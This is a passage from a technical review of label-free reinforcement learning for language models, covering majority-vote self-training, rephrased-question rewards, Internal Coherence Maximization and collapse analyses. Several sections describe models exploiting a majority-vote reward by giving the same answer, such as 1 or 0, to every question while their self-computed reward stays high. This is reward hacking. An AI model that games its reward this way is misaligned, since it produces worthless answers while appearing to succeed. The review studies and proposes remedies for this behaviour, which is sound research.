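Sampling more answers to the same question can't show whether a model's majority answer is right, but its answers to rephrased or related questions may help. A model that gives A for one wording of a problem and B for another must be wrong at least once, and so must a model that accepts two contradictory claims. Several methods from 2025 train on this kind of consistency across inputs. An older method compares only repeated answers to the same question, and does so once, before training begins.

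### One round of fine-tuning on majority answers

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which introduced voting over sampled solutions, suggested fine-tuning a model on the winning solutions so that it would need only one attempt. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, did this with Google's PaLM-540B:

1. The model sees a few worked examples written by people and then writes 32 solutions to each training question.
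2. A program finds the most frequent final answer and keeps every solution that reaches it.
3. The program copies each solution into four formats, with or without examples in the prompt and with or without the reasoning in the answer.
4. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains the model on these texts for 10,000 steps.

Accuracy rose on all six test sets, whose questions were separate from the training questions. The table gives four of them, in percent.

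| Test set | One solution, before | One solution, after | Vote, before | Vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.5 | 73.5 | 74.4 | 82.1 |
| DROP (numerical questions about a text) | 70.6 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 83.0 |
| OpenBookQA (common sense) | 86.4 | 93.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 |
| ANLI-A3 (whether one statement follows from another) | 60.6 | 67.3 | 63.4 | 67.9 |

The accuracy of the vote itself rose by 4 to 8 points on these four sets, so some majority answers changed from wrong to right, as in the later TTRL experiments. Training on a mixture of all six sets also improved accuracy on other tasks, for example from 35.8% to 39.0% on AQUA, a set of algebra problems.

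The procedure gives less weight to majority answers with weaker support. If 30 of 32 solutions agree, the question yields 120 training texts, but if only eight agree, it yields 32. On GSM8K, Huang and colleagues found that wrong majority answers usually had fewer supporting solutions. GRPO can instead give more weight to weakly supported answers when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

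The labels also stay fixed, unlike in continual reinforcement learning. The original model writes all the solutions before training starts, so training can't add votes for a wrong answer by making it more frequent. But the labels don't improve either, and Wilson and colleagues found old votes less useful than fresh ones.

A second round of training would reintroduce the feedback. After the first round, the best sampling temperature for voting rose from 0.7 to 1.2, which Huang and colleagues attribute to lower entropy in the model's outputs. New samples at the old temperature would therefore agree more, whether or not they were right.

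The method also needs a model that is already capable. On UL2, a weaker public model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 5.4% to 6.1%, and accuracy on one of the inference sets fell slightly.

### Rephrased questions as a source of labels

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the continual training but takes each question's label from a source other than the model's current answers to it. In the first version, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites every question before training, changing the wording and setting but keeping the mathematics and the answer. The model being trained then writes eight answers to each wording, and the majority answer to each wording becomes the pseudo-label for the other.

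Suppose a model answers A five times and B three times on the original question, and A twice and B six times on a rewritten version. Ordinary majority voting would reinforce A on the original and B on the rewrite. If each version instead uses the other's majority answer as its label, the three B's are rewarded on the original and the two A's on the rewrite, so neither majority answer is reinforced. When both versions have the same majority answer, the rewards are the same as in ordinary voting.

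Exchanging labels between two wordings of a question doesn't by itself make the labels more accurate. If the vote is right for 70% of wordings, independently for each, the labels are 70% correct with or without the exchange. Ordinary voting strengthens a wrong majority on 30% of questions, while the exchange does so only when both wordings produce the same wrong answer, which happens on at most 9%. But on 21% of questions, the exchange replaces a correct majority answer with a wrong label. Training only when the two votes agree would make the labels at least 84% correct, but could skip 42% of the questions or more.

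The second version uses a slowly changing copy of the model, called the teacher. The teacher writes its own eight answers to each question, and their majority is the label for the answers of the model in training (the student). After each step, the program updates the teacher's parameters:

teacher ← α · teacher + (1 − α) · student

The weight α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. In a run of 300 steps, the original model's parameters would still make up about 22% of the final teacher. A change in the student's answers therefore affects the labels only gradually, so the student can't immediately raise its reward by making its own answers more uniform. A third version combines the teacher with the rephrased questions.

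Zhang and colleagues trained on one of two sets of mathematics questions, MATH (7,500 questions) or DAPO-14k (roughly 14,100), with 128 questions per update and about three passes. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, across MATH500, GSM8K, AMC and AIME 2024.

| Model | Training set | Before | Majority vote | Rephrasing | Teacher | Both | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH | 31.2 | 58.6 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 59.9 | 60.3 |
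| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH | 30.8 | 55.7 | 57.5 | 56.2 | 57.7 | 58.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH | 29.8 | 38.8 | 40.9 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | DAPO-14k | 31.2 | 57.9 | 57.4 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | DAPO-14k | 30.8 | 46.9 | 51.0 | 58.1 | 58.4 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | DAPO-14k | 29.8 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 39.0 | 38.9 | 40.7 |

On MATH, all three versions beat ordinary voting by 0.5 to 3 points. On DAPO-14k, the teacher helped much more, but rephrasing alone helped less, and not at all for the 8B model. At least one majority-vote score in the table also makes voting look better than it was, because the 46.9% for Qwen3-4B-Base comes from before the model's accuracy collapsed to 4.9% on GSM8K and zero on AIME.

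The methods differed more in the accuracy of their labels. During training on MATH, the accuracy of ordinary majority votes peaked early and then fell sharply, especially on the harder questions. With rephrasing, accuracy held steady for both wordings and ended higher on all three models that Zhang and colleagues examined. On DAPO-14k, ordinary votes improved briefly and then fell to almost zero accuracy, while the teacher's votes kept improving. The accuracy of a teacher that never changed stayed flat, at around 25% for Qwen3-4B-Base.

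### What rephrasing adds

Part of the gain from rephrasing comes from having more questions. Zhang and colleagues trained on the original and rewritten MATH questions together, labelling each question by its own vote. The 8B model averaged 59.8% on the four benchmarks, compared with 58.6% when trained on the original questions alone and 60.3% with exchanged labels. The Llama model averaged 40.0%, compared with 38.8% and 40.9%. More than half of each gain therefore came without exchanging labels, though these scores don't show whether a run would later collapse.

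The method also depends on the model that rewrites the questions. Replacing Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-8B as the rewriter lowered the 8B model's average only from 60.3% to 59.5%. Qwen3-1.7B produced a usable rewrite for just 27% of the questions, and the average fell to 56.9%, below that of ordinary voting.

Rephrasing didn't prevent collapse on DAPO-14k. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rewritten MATH questions differed more from their originals than the rewritten DAPO-14k questions did, and a larger model's ratings of vocabulary and sentence structure support this. But the DAPO-14k runs were also longer, at 300 to 330 steps compared with 170 to 220. The model may also have found an answer that wins the vote under any wording. In one example, a model trained by ordinary voting correctly worked out 142 but gave 0 as its final answer. If it gave 0 for every question, its answers to the two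 wordings would always match.

A smaller experiment trained the models on the 83 AMC questions themselves, without their answers, which is test-time adaptation in the strict sense. The table shows average accuracy over 64 samples and pass@64.

| Model | Measure | Before | Majority vote | Rephrasing | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Average accuracy | 17.3 | 44.4 | 45.8 | 41.6 |
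| Qwen2.5-7B | pass@64 | 75.9 | 85.5 | 73.5 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Average accuracy | 21.0 | 51.4 | 53.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | pass@64 | 86.8 | 85.5 | 84.3 | 91.6 |

Rephrasing gave the highest average accuracy but left each model with two fewer solvable questions than before training. A difference that small could be chance, but we would also expect this pattern if agreement between two wordings concentrates the answers faster, including on questions where the majority answer to both wordings is wrong. The teacher gave lower average accuracy but left more questions solvable.

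### Labels that predict one another

Agreement can also extend across different questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, choose labels for a whole dataset so that each label is easy to predict from the others. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), applies to judgements, such as whether a solution is correct or which of two replies is better. It scores a set of labels by

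U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ its proposed label, P the probability that a pretrained model gives this label after reading the other labelled examples, I the number of logical contradictions, and α a weight. If four labels each have a probability of 0.9 given the other three, the sum of their log probabilities is −0.42. If flipping one label lowers its own probability to 0.1 and each of the others to 0.7, the sum drops to −3.37.

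Giving every example the same label would also make the labels predictable. The penalty I is meant to prevent this, using simple rules such as "two different answers to one question cannot both be true". Without the rules, the search almost always gave every example the same label on one task, a comparison of chatbot replies.

Trying every combination of labels would take too long, so the program searches step by step. It starts with about eight random labels, picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves and sometimes if the score falls, though less often as the search goes on. It can revisit examples and correct early mistakes. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately.

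Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 base models on the labels and measured accuracy on separate test examples.

| Task | Prompting only | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a GSM8K problem correct? | 48 | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 60 | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 50 | 68.0 | 65.5 (one crowd worker's labels) |
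| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | – | 79.7 | 80.5 (correct labels) |

Five people who tried the blog task got about 60% right. The pretrained models evidently had most of the ability these tasks need, because training on their own labels worked almost as well as training on the correct ones. In the terms used for reasoning models, their poor accuracy under prompting was mainly an expression failure. The comparison with crowd workers is less informative, since each training label came from one person while each test label came from a vote of four.

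Wen and colleagues also compared the ICM labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random, and prompts containing the ICM labels gave much better results. This looks like the reverse of Wilson and colleagues' finding that, in reinforcement learning, random errors do little harm and shared errors do more. ICM's errors probably do less damage in prompts because they are consistent with how the model already represents the task. That consistency helps accuracy, but it also means that training on these labels probably won't correct the errors.

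### A concept the model does not hold

To find the method's limits, Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. The model had to judge which of two poems was better, and only one of them mentioned the sun. With ICM labels, Llama 70B did no better than guessing. Labels that follow the sun rule would be consistent and probably easy to predict from one another, but so would labels that follow an ordinary idea of a good poem. Without any correct labels, nothing in the score favors the sun rule.

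*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of this dependence. It treats ICM and related methods as a search for the set of answers with the highest joint probability under the pretrained model, or equivalently the one with the shortest description. The paper calls the pipeline semi-supervised because the step without labels relies on what the model learned in pretraining. On this account, ICM can recover a concept that is common in the training text much more easily than one person's arbitrary taste.

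The same limit may explain some results with stronger models. In its summary of the first version, Anthropic, where many of the researchers work, said that with the small Claude 3.5 Haiku, a reward model trained with ICM beat one trained on human labels. With Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 preference pairs, the one trained on human labels was better on average. Human labels helped most on two difficult test sets, where they raised accuracy to 66% while most other reward models stayed near chance. Assistants trained with the two Sonnet reward models still scored about the same overall. The ICM version was better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another reward model did the scoring, so the scores don't directly measure correctness.

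It is also unclear how much ICM's search contributes to its results. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, tests simpler methods on the same datasets to find out which parts of ICM are useful. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog reports that one simple method often produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less computation. The model labels the examples, then relabels them over several rounds, each time with some of its own earlier labels in the prompt. If this generally works, much of the benefit may come from showing the model what the task looks like, which would again be a matter of helping the model express what it already knows.

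An alternative is to train on easy examples with reliable labels and hope the skill carries over to hard ones. A commenter on the post by Shrivastava and colleagues warns that this doesn't work well when the hard examples differ too much from the easy ones.

### The counterpart for images

Vision researchers have long required a classifier to give the same prediction for altered copies of an image. MEMO, which Marvin Zhang, Sergey Levine and Chelsea Finn introduced in 2021, applies this idea to a single test image. A program makes many copies with random crops, colour changes and similar alterations, and averages the classifier's probabilities over them. It then changes the parameters to lower the entropy of the average:

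H(p̄), where p̄ = (1/B) Σ p(y | copy b)

Suppose there are B = 2 copies and two categories, and the classifier gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for one copy and 0.1 and 0.9 for the other. Each prediction has an entropy of only 0.33, but their average is an even split with an entropy of 0.69. Minimizing the entropy of each prediction separately could make both certain but contradictory. The average has low entropy only when the predictions are both confident and consistent.

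The closest language-model counterpart would pool the answers to all wordings of a question before voting. In the example with exchanged labels, B would win the pooled vote nine to seven, and the model would be trained towards B on both wordings. MEMO also restores the original parameters after each image, so a mistake on one image can't affect the next. Co-rewarding keeps its parameter changes, so the model can improve over time, but errors can also build up.

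A small crop or colour change rarely affects what an image shows, so a program can make dozens of altered copies with little compute. Rewriting a mathematics problem without changing its answer takes a capable model, and Co-rewarding uses one rewrite per question.

Training for consistency between altered copies of an image may suit natural shifts better than training for confidence alone. In the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, AdaContrast, which trains on altered copies, gained far more than Tent on DomainNet126, though it did badly on ImageNet-C. AdaContrast also changed more of the network and made more use of the test set than Tent did, so its gain may not come from consistency.

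### Errors that survive agreement

Rephrasing can expose errors that depend on how a question is presented. For example, Ding's test with shuffled answer options showed that some of GPT-4.1 mini's agreement came from their order. More samples with the options in the same order would not have revealed this. The same applies when a model misreads an ambiguous phrase, or recognises a familiar problem and gives the published answer even though one number has changed.

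An error in method usually survives rephrasing. A model that averages the two speeds of a return trip, 30 and 60 miles per hour, will answer 45 however the question is worded. Related questions can catch this error. If the road is 60 miles long, the model may correctly say that the trip takes two hours out and one hour back, and that 120 miles in three hours is 40 miles per hour, which contradicts 45. The contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong, but a method that weighs all the labels together may favour the answer that fits more of the others.

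A model can also pass this test while holding a widespread misconception, if it has learned a whole set of claims that support it. The TruthfulQA result is encouraging because many people answer the benchmark's questions wrongly, yet the 70B model's own labels still led to 90.9% accuracy. A Llama 8B model fell moderately short of training on correct labels, so the larger model may have done better because it had learned the true claims as well as the popular ones.

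To measure how many errors rephrasing can correct, one could take questions where the model's majority answer is wrong, rewrite each in many ways, and count how often the majority answer changes and how often it becomes correct.

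## Collapse when training on a model's own signal continues

Lock-in stops a model's answers from changing, one question at a time. Longer training can also cause collapse, in which the model's answers to every question get worse at once, including questions it never trained on, while the reward it computes for itself stays high or keeps rising. This happened in some of the majority-vote runs that Zhang and colleagues compared with Co-rewarding.

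### Self-Rewarded Training on three question sets

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) introduced Self-Rewarded Training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same majority-vote reward as TTRL, but mostly on large sets of questions, and then tested it on different ones. For each update, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 16 questions. The vote-counting program ignored responses it could not read and dropped questions with no readable responses. They updated the model with RLOO and a small penalty (coefficient 0.001) for moving away from the starting model.

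The three training sets were MATH, old AIME problems, and DAPO, a harder collection mostly from a website for competition training. Shafayat and colleagues also trained on each set with gold rewards, and measured average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

| Training set | Questions | Updates in one pass | Majority vote compared with gold rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12,000 | 750 | About equal, but collapse after more than two passes |
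| AIME 1983–2023 | 919 | 57 | About equal over ten passes |
| DAPO | 17,398 | 1,087 | Equal at first, peak at 400 to 600 updates, then collapse |

The model trained on its own votes peaked at about twice the untrained model's accuracy, whichever set it trained on. On DAPO, the peak was about 75% of the accuracy that training on gold labels eventually reached. The model had by then seen little more than half of the questions, each only once, so repetition did not cause the decline. The AIME run is less reassuring than it looks, because ten passes over 919 questions take only about 575 updates, which is roughly when the DAPO run peaked.

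When accuracy on DAPO fell, the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence between the model and its starting version both jumped. After 1,200 updates, the model answered 1 to every question, surrounded by unrelated words. For a question about how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5 (there are eight), it output "espionage" and then 1. The wording was almost random and the answer never changed, so entropy over texts was high while entropy over answers was zero. Entropy rewards instead lead the model to repeat itself. Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model, also collapsed on DAPO.

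### Why a fixed answer earns the maximum reward

A majority-vote reward, averaged over the responses to a question, equals the share of responses that give the most frequent answer. If 18 of 32 responses agree, the average is 0.56. If all 32 agree, it is 1, the maximum, whether or not the answer is correct. A model that solves every question therefore earns the maximum reward, but so does a model that gives the same answer to every question. Both policies are optimal for this reward, and the second is much easier to learn. Shafayat and colleagues therefore expect long training to end in the second policy whenever agreeing is easier than solving the questions.

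Once a model has reached this state, its reward can't move it out, since 32 identical answers all have an advantage of zero. Even gold rewards would hardly help, because 32 equally wrong responses would also get the same score. Only questions on which the model still occasionally varied its answer would provide any signal.

Hard questions probably lead the model to this state. Suppose that 29 of the 32 responses to a hard problem all give different answers and the other three give 1, a common answer in mathematics. The vote picks 1, and those three responses get an advantage of about +0.9. If this happens on many questions, the updates push the model towards answering 1 regardless of the problem. Wilson and colleagues' analysis implies that a large batch does not average out such errors. Shafayat and colleagues did not test this mechanism, but it fits their observation that training on the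 harder set led to earlier collapse.

### The theory of sharpening

He and colleagues investigated whether such failures have a common cause. They sort label-free rewards by source. Intrinsic rewards use only the model's own outputs. Some measure certainty, through entropy, self-certainty or the probability of an answer, and others measure agreement across samples, rephrasings or several models, through votes. External rewards use something outside the model. One kind uses unlabeled text, for example by rewarding correct predictions of the next word. Another uses problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as writing programs that must pass tests or proofs that a proof checker can verify.

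Their theory concerns intrinsic rewards. Take one question, and let p be the share of the model's probability on the majority answer. Training maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, so a larger β holds the model closer to the reference. If the reference is the current model and training continues until this objective reaches its maximum, the new share is

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

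Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a share of 40% becomes 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds. Real updates make only part of this change, so the share grows more slowly in practice. He and colleagues conclude that, if the majority answer never changes, all the probability ends up on it. They argue less formally that other intrinsic rewards sharpen the model's initial preferences similarly. On this view, accuracy rises at first because the model's favourite answers are mostly right, but suffers where they are wrong.

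The theory explains the early gain and lock-in better than it explains collapse. If training only strengthened each question's initial majority, final accuracy would equal that of the untrained model's majority vote, well above zero. A model that answers 1 to everything no longer gives most of its initial majority answers. For that to happen, updates on some questions must change the answers to others, which a theorem about a single question does not cover.

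One of their own measurements also contradicts the assumption that majorities never change. Single samples after TTRL were more accurate than a vote over 1,024 samples before it, by 48.9% to 37.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and by 68.1% to 50.8% for the 7B version, so some wrong majorities must have become right. They label the benchmark AIME 2024, but the trained scores match those that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC, so the figures probably come from AMC.

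### Rise and fall across rewards and settings

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five intrinsic rewards, normally with 64 questions per update and eight responses to each. Early on, training with the majority-vote reward matched or beat training with gold rewards. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy on new questions fell. Self-certainty and the majority vote lasted longest before failing. The reward based on the raw probability of the whole answer led to ever shorter answers, and the average-entropy reward led to repetition.

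They also varied the training settings to see whether better engineering would prevent the decline:

- With 32 responses per question, majority voting collapsed within 180 updates, and with 16 responses within 220. With eight or fewer, it lasted a full pass through the questions.
- Splitting each batch so finely that the program updated the model after every question, using responses it had written earlier, caused collapse within 20 steps.
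- Sampling at a temperature of 1.0 worked best. Lower temperatures made the labels unstable, and 1.2 delayed the decline but lowered the peak.

More responses probably make the model collapse sooner because the leading answer then loses the vote less often, which speeds up sharpening on every question. Even with the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed at around 1,000 updates, or about four passes through the data.

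He and colleagues infer that collapse is a basic limit of intrinsic rewards and that tuning can only postpone it. Their evidence is strong for these five rewards on mathematics questions, but weaker for intrinsic rewards in general, because their tuning did not cover methods that change the source of the votes or which tokens the update affects.

### Small test sets

The number of different questions matters more than any of those settings. He and colleagues drew subsets of 32 to 16,384 questions from DAPO and trained on each for 600 updates. Training remained stable on 32 and 128 questions but collapsed on 512 or more. Repeated runs on 32 and 512 questions gave the same results with all three random seeds. At the end of training, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 on 32 questions and about twice that on 512.

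A small set probably prevents collapse because once the model gives a single answer to each of the 32 questions, every advantage is zero and the updates stop. In a large set, the answers to some questions still disagree, and a habit that produces agreement everywhere is rewarded on all of them. Shafayat and colleagues give the same explanation for their run on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, where the model settled on one answer to nearly every question but its accuracy stayed high.

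The drawback of this stability is that training on a small set locks in wrong answers to particular questions, while training on a large set risks losing general ability. When the goal is to do well on a fixed set of test questions, locking in some wrong answers is usually the lesser problem. He et al. trained the same model on the 40 questions of AMC 2023, and accuracy rose and then levelled off on both those questions and AIME 2024. Shafayat et al. measured the benefit more strictly by comparing votes over 32 samples before and after training on the test questions. They found a modest improvement, which was larger on larger test sets.

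He et al. ran an experiment similar to the one in which Press et al. adapted an image classifier only on its mistakes. They chose 32 questions on which the untrained model's most common answer was wrong and appeared in more than 40% of 64 samples. After about 100 updates, none of the pseudo-labels was right, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved. Wrong labels can therefore help language models on new questions too. But the experiment covers one base model and does not separate better reasoning from better-finished responses, so the gain may have come largely from repairing expression failures.

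They also trained the model on single problems, using a confidence reward that mostly favoured wrong responses. Training on any one of six such problems led the model to solve two other problems that it had previously failed. Those two are a favourable test, because the model had also learned to solve them in an earlier experiment that trained on them directly. In that experiment, the model trained on 25 problems one at a time, and its most likely response changed between right and wrong on only three.

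### The Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues propose using collapse to help choose a base model for reinforcement learning, which normally requires training several candidates and comparing them. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the number of updates under a majority-vote reward before a model's reward accuracy, the share of responses whose vote reward equals the gold reward, falls below 1%. A model whose confident answers are mostly right should take more updates to collapse, and should also gain more from training with gold rewards.

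They tested this on seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. With settings chosen to bring on collapse quickly, the models lasted 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 updates before collapsing. Models that lasted longer gained more on AIME 2024 from a full pass of gold training. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1, a common measure of how much a model could improve. They estimated that finding the collapse step also took 5.6 times fewer tokens than gold training.

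The seven values fall into a low group and a high group, so much of the correlation could come from the difference between the groups, and the measure may rank similar models less well. Reward accuracy, as He and colleagues define it, compares each reward with a gold one, although they say the indicator needs no correct answers. A sudden jump in the vote's reward might work instead, since Shafayat and colleagues saw one when accuracy fell, but it would have to be checked against the original measure.

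### Stopping, fixed labels and easier questions

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy collapses. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy on different test sets peaked at nearly the same update, so any of them could be used to decide when to stop. Holding out 1% of DAPO with correct answers, about 174 problems, was enough to keep accuracy on the other sets close to its best. The method therefore needs almost no labels. Stopping early limits the loss of accuracy but doesn't raise the peak, which on DAPO was still well below that of training on correct answers.

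A second approach removes the feedback between answers and labels. The untrained model votes once on every question, and those votes become fixed labels for training. A model that gives the same answer to every question can't earn the maximum reward, because the labels differ between questions and no longer depend on its current answers. On DAPO, this was much more stable than voting afresh at each update and about as accurate. Wilson and colleagues found that old votes lose much of their value after 20 updates, so fixed labels probably trade some speed for stability.

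Training on easier questions worked best. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO on which the untrained model's samples agreed most, a selection that requires no labels. The model did not collapse over three passes, and it reached about the same accuracy as training with gold labels on the whole set. The comparison is fair in length because three passes over a third of the questions take as many updates as one pass over all of them. But the average reward climbed quickly to about 0.9, which left little to learn from, and Shafayat and colleagues warn that the model could still collapse with more training.

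### Penalties for leaving the starting model

Penalising KL divergence from the starting model has done little so far to prevent collapse, though it seems the natural defence because the divergence jumps just as accuracy falls. Shafayat et al.'s models collapsed despite a penalty coefficient of 0.001. He et al. found that a coefficient of 0.005 delayed the collapse of majority voting by only about 40 updates and made training less steady.

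The formula for sharpening suggests that these penalties may have been too weak. If the reference stays fixed at the starting model, the penalty lets the majority answer's odds grow by a factor of at most e^(1/β). With β = 0.4, an answer that starts with 40% of the probability can rise to at most 89%. With β = 0.005, the limit is e^200, too large to have any practical effect. Training programs often compute the penalty per token, so the coefficients don't translate exactly, but a difference this large would probably remain after conversion. A penalty strong enough to matter would also hold back useful changes, and neither study reports testing one.

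### Several models judging one another

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, trace the instability to policy–reward coupling, in which the model that writes the answers also determines their rewards. For a group of G responses they measure it as

coupling = 1 − (1/G) Σ |r_i − r̃_i|

where r_i is the reward used in training and r̃_i is the reward the response would get from its own model's samples alone. When one model votes on its own answers, the two are identical and coupling has its maximum value of 1. Strong coupling speeds up learning when the majority is right and entrenches the error when it is wrong.

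They tested the consequences by corrupting gold rewards in controlled ways, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 375,000 arithmetic problems. For the same total amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones, because a false reward makes a wrong answer more probable, while a missing reward weakens a correct update. As training goes on, the errors of majority voting shift towards rewarding wrong answers.

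Their method, RLER, reduces coupling by pooling the answers of two copies of the model:

1. Each copy writes eight answers to every question, and the program takes the majority answer of all 16.
2. An answer's reward is a mixture of the vote (1 or 0) and the answer's share of the pool. The vote counts for more when the pool is confident.
3. The program trains on fewer of the majority's responses when confidence is low.
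4. Each copy learns from its own half of the questions, so that the two stay different.
5. After training, the program merges the copies into one model.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, with 16 responses per question in each case.

| Reward | Single answer | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Gold | 38.9 | 55.5 |
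| Two copies (RLER) | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 33.7 | 48.3 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Answer's share of the samples | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Model's judgement of its own answers | 13.4 | 22.5 |

RLER finished 4.5 points above the ordinary vote and 1.4 below gold rewards. Its accuracy kept improving as Tan and colleagues increased the training data from 8,000 to 1,024,000 samples, while the self-rewarding method they compared it with was less steady. Removing the second copy reduced accuracy more than removing any other part of the method.

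Training with any of the label-free rewards lowered pass@8, the share of questions with at least one right answer among eight attempts. Single attempts became more accurate with all of these rewards except the model's judgement of its own answers. We would expect this combination if training had eliminated some right answers that were in the minority. RLER lowered pass@8 the least. Two copies of one model presumably share most of their misconceptions, and when the pooled majority was wrong, 50.5% of the reward was still wrong, compared with 65.5% when the program trained on all 16 responses.

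The last row of the table tempers He and colleagues' optimism about self-checking. They had Qwen3 models judge their own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. Accuracy kept improving, rising from above 60% to over 80% for an instruction-tuned 1.7B model. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, however, accuracy fell to about half its starting value when a model judged its own answers. Checking a Countdown solution takes only a little arithmetic, while checking an answer to a competition problem can be nearly as hard as solving it. Self-checking therefore seems to help only where checking is much easier than solving.

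### Updating only some of the tokens

*SPINE* (Wu, George and colleagues, 2025) keeps the majority vote but changes which parts of a response the update affects. It builds on the observation that most tokens in a chain of reasoning have low entropy because the text before them almost determines them. About a fifth have high entropy and mark points where the reasoning could go in different directions. In Yeo and colleagues' restart experiment, continuations from high-entropy points led to different outcomes far more often, which supports this view.

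SPINE ranks the tokens of each response by entropy and applies the reward only to the top 20%. It also penalises the model's distance from the starting model at these tokens. Another penalty, called the entropy band, applies when their entropy falls outside the 10th to 50th percentiles of the selected tokens, which discourages the model from becoming either completely certain or erratic there.

Wu and colleagues trained on each benchmark's own questions without the answers. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B's most likely response, in percent.

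| Benchmark | Before training | Majority vote | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 26.7 | 36.7 |
| AMC | 38.6 | 53.0 | 61.5 |
| MATH-500 | 71.6 | 79.9 | 81.4 |
| GPQA | 9.1 | 29.9 | 36.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge across subjects) | 58.2 | 71.2 | 72.7 |

The method gains an average of 5.5 points over plain voting. An experiment on three benchmarks added the method's parts one at a time. Plain voting averaged 27.6%, restricting updates to high-entropy tokens raised this to 30.8%, and adding the entropy band raised it to 34.0%, so each part supplied about half of the improvement.

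GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The model scored only 9.1% before this training, probably because many of its responses contained no answer that the program could read. Much of the rise to 29.9% under plain voting may therefore have come from the model finishing more of its responses. During that run, the vote's reward soon reached 1 and the responses became much shorter. With SPINE, the reward rose more slowly, the responses shrank only slightly, and accuracy was higher and steadier. Wu and colleagues used one random seed, and they acknowledge that the method can still reinforce errors when the consensus is consistently wrong. Their test sets were also small, so it is unclear whether SPINE would prevent the kind of collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw on thousands of questions.

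### Resets and ZeroSiam

Press and colleagues found the same rise and fall in image classifiers adapted with Tent. A collapsed classifier that puts every image in one category with full confidence has zero entropy, just as a language model that gives every question the same answer gets the highest possible vote reward. In both fields, the training objective keeps improving during the decline, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. Easier data delays the decline in both. Tent kept its accuracy on CIFAR-10 through a very long run, and a language model trained on the easiest third of DAPO stayed stable for as long as Shafayat and colleagues trained it.

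RDumb's reset every 1,000 steps suits image adaptation because a classifier regains most of its improvement quickly. Tent made nearly all of its gain on ImageNet-C in a single pass of about 780 batches per corruption. A language model loses more from a reset. On DAPO, Self-Rewarded Training peaked after 400 to 600 updates, so a reset at 1,000 would come too late, and an earlier one would discard skills that took hundreds of updates to build. Choosing the interval would also require some labels, which could be used for early stopping instead. Fixed labels from the untrained model offer part of the benefit of a reset, since they prevent the targets from drifting while the parameters continue to improve.

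*ZeroSiam* (2025) offers a remedy for both fields. It describes two ways a model can lower its entropy without learning anything. The model can send every prediction to a dominant category, or it can multiply all the logits by the same factor. If three options have logits of 1, 0 and 0, the first has a probability of 58%, and multiplying the logits by three raises this to 91% without changing which option leads.

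To block these shortcuts, *ZeroSiam* uses an asymmetric Siamese architecture. A Siamese network computes two versions of its output for the same input and trains them to agree. If both versions can change freely, they can agree by becoming the same constant for every input, so asymmetric designs treat the two differently, for example by letting the training signal flow through only one of them. In tests on image adaptation, *ZeroSiam* was more stable than earlier methods, with negligible overhead. The same held for language-model reasoning, and the tests included very small models that collapse easily. The paper also reports better accuracy in runs where no collapse occurs, which suggests that the same shortcuts distort training even when they don't cause collapse.

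This is the closest the two lines of research come to sharing a remedy, but it only addresses entropy minimization. A majority-vote reward compares only finished answers, so a model could still earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer every time, whatever its logits are.

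## Other starting models and other subjects

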